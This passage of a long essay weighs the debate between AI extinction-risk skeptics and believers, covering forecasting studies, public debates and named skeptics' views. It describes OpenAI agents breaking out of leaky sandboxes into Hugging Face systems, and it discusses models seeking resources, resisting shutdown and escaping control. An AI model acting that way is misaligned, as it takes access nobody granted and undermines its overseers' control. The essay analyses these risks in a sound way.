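| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Believers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' estimates hardly changed. Five skeptics raised theirs for reasons other than a typing error and four lowered theirs, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose. Six believers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but mostly not because of the skeptics. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had changed, culminating in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of 30 May. That person took the warnings as a sign that the world might act in time.

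Ignorance of the arguments doesn't easily explain the result either. At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and their lists for the opposing side closely matched that side's own. Skeptics could explain why a machine with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown, and believers could explain why killing everyone is hard. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and a good summary doesn't prove deep understanding. But Field's suggestion that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments does not fit skeptics who studied them for 80 hours and finished with an estimate of 0.12%.

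Scholars in other fields also sometimes keep their views after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their disagreement with a joint experiment, but the AI forecasters could not, because they were arguing about the year 2100.

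### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone, given that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while believers thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely beside machines much smarter than they are.

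Each side estimated the risk in a way that suited its starting point. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while believers multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive.

Suppose extinction requires four steps: someone builds machines far more capable than people, the machines acquire dangerous goals, attempts to control them fail, and they find a way to kill everyone. If each step has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose instead that survival requires four successes: researchers learn to give machines the right goals, every leading developer uses the method, governments stop reckless newcomers, and the arrangement holds as the machines improve. If each success has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance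 of survival is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster even though each step is likely to succeed.

The arithmetic is right both times. A house with four smoke alarms burns without warning only if all four fail, while a chain with four links breaks if any one of them does. Skeptics think of humanity's defences as alarms and believers think of them as links. One believer, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael, managed to describe both views in almost the same words, writing "extinction looks conjunctive" for the skeptics' best argument and "non-extinction looks conjunctive" for the believers'. (A conjunctive event is one that needs several things to happen together.)

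Neither calculation is much use without an argument for its list of steps. Anyone can lower the estimated chance of extinction, or of survival, by splitting one step into three and guessing a modest probability for each. The steps also depend on one another. A machine clever enough to escape control is more likely to find a way of killing people, so a skeptic who treats the steps as independent will underestimate the chance of extinction. A believer will overestimate it by forgetting that a world able to solve one safety problem is more likely to solve the next.

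History doesn't settle the matter either. Skeptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, and that earlier alarms, such as the one about the Y2K computer bug, were followed by little harm. Believers pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are imperfect, since mammoths did not design humans and the Y2K bug was not intelligent. One believer did lower their estimate of the risk after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared, so evidence can change at least part of a person's initial view.

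The two sides also disagreed about evidence more generally. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future, whatever the subject. One of them, Blake, said on a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Believers thought that past rates were a poor guide to something without precedent, so they had to reason from how such machines would work. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that believers hoping for specific refutations may be disappointed when skeptics keep repeating that the future is hard to predict. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 60%, but it gives less support to an estimate of 0.1%, which is also a forecast about the year 2100 and a much more confident one.

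This disagreement matters more to the burden of proof than any of the study's percentages. People can decide how much evidence a claim needs only after deciding what to expect without that evidence, so anyone who says that one side owes extraordinary evidence has already accepted the other side's starting point. The 22 participants agreed on the rule for the burden in belief, but after two months of argument each side still thought that the other had to meet that burden.

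### The best crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and what they would think about the risk if the event happened.

The best question for reducing disagreement concerned ARC Evals, now called METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous. Will it, or a similar group, conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory? The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 has made that less hypothetical than it was. These were the median answers in spring 2023:

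| Group | Chance of such a finding | Risk estimate before | Estimate if evaluators find it | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Believers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |

Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs, but it does show how differently the two sides would react. Skeptics would become ten times as worried if an evaluator found these abilities by 2030, though they thought that very unlikely. Believers would become a little less worried if no evaluator had found them by then.

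Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether evaluators find the abilities should close about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical believer, or roughly 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. For that pair, the gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing. If evaluators did find the abilities, the believer's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% and the skeptic's only from 0.20% to 0.22%, which would widen the gap.

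The gap can also be measured as a ratio instead of in percentage points. By the group medians, the believers' initial estimate was 250 times as high as the skeptics'. A positive finding would cut the ratio to 25, while no finding would leave it at about 228. By this measure, most of the change would come from the skeptics, provided the evidence they ask for turns up.

People who agree on a test can still expect little from it, because someone with a very low estimate of the risk has to think that alarming evidence is unlikely. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that new evidence would raise their estimate to 1%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 percentage points to their present estimate, more than the 0.1% they started with. To be consistent, they can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that alarming.

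Each side can learn from the crux what evidence the other would accept. Most skeptics in the study wanted a demonstration in a real system, as skeptics had before 2023. Only one, James, argued that even these abilities would probably not be dangerous, because a model might have them only barely and people would respond by strengthening the safeguards. Believers disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would take it as a sign that dangerous machines were coming sooner, while others thought it would be good news that the testers had caught the problem.

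These numbers are not very reliable. When participants answered an almost identical question earlier, spending about ten minutes on it instead of an hour, the skeptics' median after a positive finding was 0.25% rather than 1%. On another question, about AI causing two disasters of increasing size, the believers' median fell from 37% in the quick version to 17% in the longer one, so one of the most worrying events on the list became mildly reassuring. People also predict their own reactions badly. Believers often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later changed their estimates because of policy.

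### Whom each side would believe

For both skeptics and believers, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more. The median believer would go from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The skeptics' median would not change if those researchers did so, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about them said it would make no difference. Gus, one of the nine, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so there was no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

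Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably trusted like-minded people to change their minds only for good reasons, and did not mean that they would copy their friends. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a list of signatures could shift the burden of proof. The skeptics would have ignored alignment researchers who became less worried, even though those researchers would, if anything, be arguing against their own interest. The skeptics would presumably give even less weight to the same researchers becoming more worried.

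Several events that often come up in public arguments about AI would have made no difference to the typical member of either group. They included faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests before release, and a party-political split over AI. More surprisingly, four peer-reviewed demonstrations of models pursuing resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals would also have made no difference. Some participants thought such papers were too easy to produce. Skeptics who ask for evidence from real systems may therefore want something more dramatic than that phrase suggests.

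### The next thousand years

Most of the disagreement did not depend on events expected by 2030. Skeptics also expected AI to become powerful. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, compared with 88% for believers. But skeptics expected the last few tasks and physical work to hold machines back, and they gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI without using it widely, compared with 4% for believers.

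The median believer expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable for the average person.

| Period | Believers | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
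| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The two sides nearly agree about the danger over the whole period, but believers expect it to come this century and then mostly pass, while skeptics expect it to be spread over a millennium. Rees said in 2015 that the dispute was basically about the timescale, which was at least half true for these 22 people. Timing can't account for the whole dispute, because the groups also disagreed about how readily machines would acquire goals that lead them to kill people.

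Several of the skeptics still supported doing something about the risk. Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant in the group thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The median skeptic put the chance of AI killing that many people within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%. People like this reject the believers' estimate but don't dismiss the subject, and they might accept much of the same burden of proof in policy.

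### Two live audiences

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". In such debates, the side proposing the motion has to prove it, so the burden of proof was on Bengio and Tegmark.

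Bengio and Tegmark's opponents in the debate, LeCun and Mitchell, did not have to agree with each other. Karl von Wendt, who believes AI poses an existential risk, reviewed the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). He summarises LeCun as accepting that superhuman AI was possible but expecting people to keep it under control, and Mitchell as expecting AI to stay below human level for a long time. These views conflict, since LeCun's safeguards would be unnecessary for now if Mitchell was right about what was coming. A side that only has to oppose a motion can use both arguments, but someone who has to justify a low estimate of the risk must eventually choose between them or say how likely each one is.

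One reader of the review complained that Tegmark kept reversing the burden of proof. According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark had argued that nobody could assume superhuman AI would be safe or impossible. The complaint is fair under the motion, because uncertainty about safety does not establish a threat. But LeCun also compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, a risk Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Opponents of the motion don't need to show that the risk is that small, and anyone who claims it is needs to support that claim.

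Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed, according to figures another reader copied from the organisers' website. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the winner is the side that gains votes. By a simple majority, Bengio and Tegmark won easily, but most of the audience already accepted the motion they had to prove.

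The swing is too small to be strong evidence. Von Wendt reports that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and he could not find out how many people replied. Munk Debates (2023) later said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals give only the net change. The result would have been the same if 20% had gone over to the skeptics and 17% had gone the other way. In any case, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both vote that AI poses a threat.

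The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 had no opposing side. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, asking, for instance, whether language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

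Participants chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%.

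That audience was not typical even of Harvard. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. The people at the talk had chosen to come, and 82% of those who answered said they had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about the arguments. After the talk, some may have felt that they should give a higher answer. Soares also co-authored the study, though respondents were anonymous.

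Soares had to answer objections to his case, but nobody on stage had to defend a low estimate of the risk. The event therefore can't show whether skeptics could have met their own burden of proof.

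## How prominent skeptics have answered since 2023

The best-known skeptics have defended low estimates of the risk since 2023, but mostly in interviews and online posts, where they can avoid objections they would rather not answer. They also disagree with one another about the AI systems themselves, the timing and why other people are worried.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion since he declined to sign the extinction statement. In October 2023 he asked on Facebook for experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up, and The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* describes the debate with Bengio that followed. His appeal could have made the skeptics' shared view common knowledge among them, as the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories had done for believers.

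By September 2026, Yann LeCun had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that any estimate of the chance of doom is a wild guess, but that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 10% and of AI catastrophe at 1% could agree with that comparison. In the 2023 Toronto debate, he had made a far stronger claim by comparing the danger to an asteroid strike.

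LeCun sounded more certain on 1 October. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article those words describe his view of a recent run of rogue AI incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reads the interview the same way.

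LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said existing AI is not smart enough to control people and, outside mathematics and software, only replays knowledge that people have accumulated. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and take over because progress comes gradually and in many fields. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

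His first two points describe existing systems and could stop being true. The exceptions he allows are also large. AI companies use software to build better AI, and a machine that does original work in software can help build its successor or break into other people's computers.

The argument from gradual progress supports his case better. If AI's abilities grow slowly, people should meet small failures before large ones and can learn from them, as aircraft engineers did. But jets became safe through decades of crashes, none of which threatened humanity. The comparison holds only while AI's failures stay small enough to survive and engineers can fix faults faster than new abilities make the fixes obsolete.

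### Andrew Ng

Ng made an unusual effort to hear the other side. In June 2023 he publicly asked people who feared extinction to explain how AI might cause it, and he recorded a conversation with Hinton about the risks. He concluded that the extinction scenarios were vague.

That December, Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). The AI researchers whom Grace's team asked about the next 100 years gave a median of 5%, which is 500,000 times as high, though their question also covered permanent disempowerment.

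The vagueness of extinction scenarios can't justify a probability as low as Ng's. If nobody can say how a disaster would happen, a listener has reason to be unsure whether it will, but not to be almost certain that it won't. Suppose four independent safeguards stood between humanity and extinction. For the overall risk to be one in 10 million, each could have only about a 1.8% chance of failing. Ng may have good grounds for such confidence, but anyone who claims it carries a heavy burden in belief.

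In 2015 he objected mainly to the timing. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was promoting them to win publicity and shape regulation. He had made the same accusation to the Senate forum, where he said large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is one of the most persistent critics of language models. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the extinction statement in May. He was more worried about misuse. In his example, people use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute ends in nuclear war (Taipei Times, 2023). He said "I don't know" about extinction.

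Two years later Marcus did give a number. *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* explains that in May 2025 he had thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely", and that by July his estimate was about 3%. He was alarmed by Grok 4, the new chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it kept making antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler, not because he thought AI had become more intelligent. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun to use Grok. Marcus feared that a powerful and reckless person could spread an AI they didn't know how to control. Few skeptics have said so plainly what raised their estimate, and 3% is not far below the researchers' median.

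In September 2026 Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. He grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but doesn't think they are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would have to explain how a motive and superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen a believer do so with any sophistication. He also thinks people at AI companies know little about the world outside their specialty, and nothing about how war works.

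This demand for a mechanism is reasonable, and it is strongest against claims of literal extinction. People live almost everywhere, differ genetically and are good at improvising, as Marcus pointed out in 2025. But those qualities protect people much less against a permanent loss of control, in which they survive but can't decide anything important. In his headline, he also rejects a forecast that few believers make, since even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over a decade expects people to be around in 2030.

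Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks are enough. He would put much of the burden of proof in policy on developers, but he rejects the extinction forecast that leads many believers to do the same.

### Melanie Mitchell

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, was LeCun's partner in the Toronto debate. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the idea that killing everyone is wrong. She also thought the subject took attention from more important ones.

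If she is right about values, the believers' argument fails at an early step, because it assumes that a machine can be very good at reaching goals without having good goals. Philosophers call this assumption the orthogonality thesis. The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from holding it, since a con artist, for example, has to understand trust very well to abuse it.

The philosophers Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who also polled experts with Bostrom, developed a more careful objection to the thesis in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the believers' argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. When believers say that machines will outgrow human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about what to aim for. But when they say that any level of intelligence can go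 with any goal, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal.

A believer can answer this objection by using the narrow sense throughout and maintaining that skill at reaching goals is enough to escape human control. Russell's coffee robot needs only that skill. It is an open question whether such a machine could outwit people in every field without also being able to reconsider its goals, and Mitchell also needs an argument for being confident that it would come to share human goals.

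### Kapoor and Narayanan

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept more about the technology than the other skeptics do. Narayanan co-wrote the rebuttal of 30 May 2023 with Lazar and Howard. He and Kapoor published their main statement, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will be like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything. They reject treating AI as a separate species that acts for itself and may become superintelligent, a habit they see in both optimists and pessimists.

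Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. An AI might design drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years of trials to find out whether they work. The claim doesn't depend on AI being weak. After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had accepted their thesis because of that disappointment might not have understood it. The warning also applies to the White House officials who took the same disappointment as proof that the believers were wrong.

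The bottlenecks are most effective at slowing uses of AI that need someone's permission. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can change how it practices medicine, but someone using AI to cause harm doesn't need the victim to adopt it. If a system could do great damage without anybody's cooperation, slow institutions would be a weak protection and might also be slow to respond.

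By November 2026 the two had moved some way toward answering this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, and called for a broad set of defences. These include alignment, but the three consider society's resilience the most neglected part. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, which the three take as evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research.

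Kapoor and colleagues disagree with believers about mechanisms and remedies, and they offer a test that could prove their own view wrong. They hardly fit the definition of a skeptic as someone who thinks the risk should not guide action.

### Arguments about motives

In autumn 2026, skeptics talked more about the people who feared AI than about the technology. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that AI leaders had their own reasons for frightening people. LeCun blamed effective altruism, which he called "super toxic", and said its followers in AI companies suffered from paranoia. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the worried young people in Silicon Valley were naive, were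 not really engineers, and resigned in ways that made them feel virtuous and important.

Ng and Hinton had already quarrelled over this in 2023. VentureBeat reported that Ng and LeCun thought the concerns were overblown, or even that big technology companies were using them to consolidate power. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a conspiracy by big companies. His answer is a good reply to the claim that the alarm is only a business strategy, but companies can still benefit from the alarm even if their leaders sincerely believe it.

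Skeptics also disagree about AI leaders' motives. Ng and Huang imply that the leaders don't mean what they say, while LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere. Marcus sides with LeCun on this point. In a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies plausible, though he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon. Skeptics also disagree about whether the warnings help AI companies. Marcus says that investors put in billions more whenever someone screams that AI will kill everyone, while LeCun calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

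Some observers saw Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as fear marketing, because he gave it weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios points out that prominent people outside the company, including Hinton, had been saying much the same for years. Constantin found that the wave of posts after Coxon's resignation came from imitation rather than coordination.

A listener who can't check the believers' arguments is right to consider their motives, because a person with money or status at stake is a weaker witness. The same applies to Huang, who sells the chips that AI companies buy, and to LeCun, whose company is building an alternative to language models. Discounting everyone's word doesn't settle the question of what AI might do.

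Jordan's interview also bears on whether dismissing the warnings has become unusual. Cerf introduced him as disagreeing with the prevailing view in Silicon Valley, and wrote that alarm had become dominant there within a few weeks. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one, and thought it harmful for such talk to dominate. He was in the minority in that account, but the head of Nvidia and the president's AI adviser took a similar view.

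### The 2025 study of popular arguments

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues complained in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that skeptics get plenty of press coverage but hardly ever set out their case rigorously in scholarly publications, naming Müller and Cannon as an exception. They rebuilt three popular arguments with explicit premises and found that none gave a compelling reason to ignore the risk. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

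The first is the distraction argument, which *Nature*'s editors had made in 2023. It holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found it mostly unsupported, including the claim that such talk turns legislators' attention to the future. California's governor, for example, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Constantin notes that Europe's AI Act lists accidents in critical industries and loss of control in the same paragraph. Swoboda and colleagues allow that some trade-offs may exist, since cleaning up biased training data may do little against a rogue machine.

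People still argue that extinction warnings distract from AI's existing harms. In September, Lennard (2026) made this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, criticizing executives who get rich while the public looks away from data centres and AI weapons. Like *Nature*, she does not estimate the risk.

According to the second argument, from human frailty, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, short-sighted or malicious, and everyone already has reasons to guard against those faults, so there is little need to study machine takeover separately. Swoboda and colleagues object that several teams could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call the teams' failure to coordinate a human frailty, but then every technological disaster would count as the result of frailty, and the advice would amount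 to "avoid mistakes". Working out which mistakes matter most may require the study of extreme scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues accept that fixing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks.

The third argument is that people will have several chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Others add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and that somebody would notice trouble and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think intervention would probably fail once a superintelligence exists, because it could hack, persuade people and copy itself. They find earlier intervention more promising, but people would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and agree not to build it. No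 leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 letter.

Their reply on the later chances depends on a strong definition of "superintelligence". They follow Bostrom in using the word for something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, and such a machine would be hard to stop. A skeptic who expects machines that are brilliant at some things and hopeless at others has not granted that definition, and can still think the later chances are worth having.

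The study also leaves out much of what the named skeptics rely on, including LeCun's claim that language models don't understand the physical world, Marcus's claim that humanity is hard to kill off, and the bottlenecks Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Its verdicts are fair to the popular arguments but don't show whether a skeptic could make a stronger case.

The complaint about scholarship was also fairer in January 2025, when it appeared, than it is now. *AI as Normal Technology* came out three months later. In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi published *AI as Social Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, tracing the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. They argue that artificial general intelligence offers no prospect of a bureaucracy that can truly do without people. An idea's origin in fiction isn't evidence against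 it, but their claim about organisations is substantive and others can test it. Skeptics still respond far more often in interviews than in work of this kind.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gave both sides a real event to interpret. OpenAI had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, saw no malice on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had acted autonomously. In August, OpenAI revealed that unauthorised message boards had played a central part. *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company described the incident as a warning shot to the world.

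LeCun blamed the incidents solely on bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing software) were leaky and horribly designed. He called the incidents "totally preventable". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

Believers think the episode shows how an ordinary goal leads a capable machine to do things nobody wanted. In September, Hinton said that an AI can become dangerous without a malicious user, because it may work out subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. He added that existing systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, not people's well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

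The two readings have more in common than their tone suggests. An insecure sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. LeCun says they tried because they were following instructions, which is very close to Russell's warning that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want.

LeCun's reading also creates a problem for his own argument. In 2019 he told Russell that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards. Seven years later, he said that one of the world's leading AI companies had built very bad safeguards and that many others don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week and called it one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". If the danger is preventable but the people in charge keep failing to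 prevent it, the case for outside inspection gets stronger.

Believers can also read too much into the incident. The agents did real damage to companies, but cheating in an exam takes far less capability than overpowering humanity. People also found out what the agents had done, and OpenAI paused its training, which is roughly what LeCun said would happen when a machine misbehaved.

The break-in also doesn't settle the crux that skeptics and believers chose in 2023, which is whether an evaluator will report by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan effectively to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. No evaluator seems to have reported this yet. In September Axios was still citing the *International AI Safety Report*'s conclusion that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but that conclusion predates the break-in. The agents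 in the break-in gained access to computers that nobody had given them, which meets part of the crux, but breaking into a company is different from copying themselves elsewhere and avoiding being switched off.

### Predictions and events

Some skeptics have predicted what language models would never do. Marcus said in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that language models were not the right solution, and that the problem of toxic output was "never going to be solved". In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that pushing a table moves an object on it.

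Other claims described the systems of the time. In a 2023 presentation, Marcus listed abstraction, arithmetic and reasoning as things that AI still struggled with, and suggested that improving deep learning would not lead to general intelligence, just as building a taller ladder would not get anyone to the moon. He was right about the systems of 2023, but by late 2026 AI was settling mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and even LeCun made an exception for mathematics. Marcus also told GZERO Media that reliable medical information would still be a long way off even with more advanced models such as ChatGPT-5. This claim is harder to judge because he didn't say how reliable the information would have to be.

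Believers' forecasts should meet the same standard. In the best-known failure, Hinton said in 2016, before he came to fear the technology, that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow-moving organisations. The dates for most of the believers' predictions about danger have not yet arrived.

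| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2021 | Nobody will solve toxic output | Unsolved, though by 2025 he found most large models better behaved than Grok |
| LeCun, 2022 | Language models won't learn what happens to objects on a pushed table | Wrong |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins mathematical olympiad gold in 2035 | Ten years too late |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI wins mathematical olympiad gold in 2030 | Five years too late |
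| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years, so training should stop | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | Window opens in 2028 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Window runs to September 2027 |

These forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember the most striking failures, so the number of rows on each side doesn't show who is winning. But most of the errors about what AI can do were underestimates, made by skeptics, superforecasters and even specialists. The errors about how AI would affect the world are more favourable to the skeptics. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar division among tasks, with rapid progress where a computer can check the answer and much less on open-ended work.

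The believers' gravest predictions are hard to assess even after their deadlines pass. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. If the ten years pass safely, the listener should still give the first forecaster about a 47% chance of having been right, because both forecasters thought a safe decade was much more likely than extinction. Humanity's survival since 2023 is therefore very weak evidence against the warnings. Failures short of extinction are more informative, which is one reason both sides argue so hard about Hugging Face.

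A failed forecast about AI's abilities damages the argument that dangerous AI must be far away because AI can't do something essential. Mitchell, Marcus and LeCun make other arguments that don't use that premise and could be right even about a machine that is excellent at mathematics. Mitchell's is about what a superintelligence would value, Marcus's is about how hard it is to kill everyone, and LeCun's is about whether engineers can contain what they build.

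A skeptic might give a 20% chance that anyone builds vastly superhuman AI this century, a 5% chance that it then escapes control, and a 10% chance that an escaped system kills everyone. Multiplied together, these come to 0.1%. If the pace of progress persuades this skeptic to raise the first figure to 90%, the total more than quadruples, to 0.45%, but stays below 1%.

However, the skeptic should also check the other two figures. Someone who badly underestimated what AI could do at mathematics may also have underestimated its ability at hacking or persuasion, and both affect whether people can keep control. How much to correct the figures depends on where they came from. A skeptic who thought machines were controllable because they were stupid has lost that reason too. One who relied on well-built safeguards has to show that companies are building them.

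## Whether expert endorsement obliges skeptics to justify themselves

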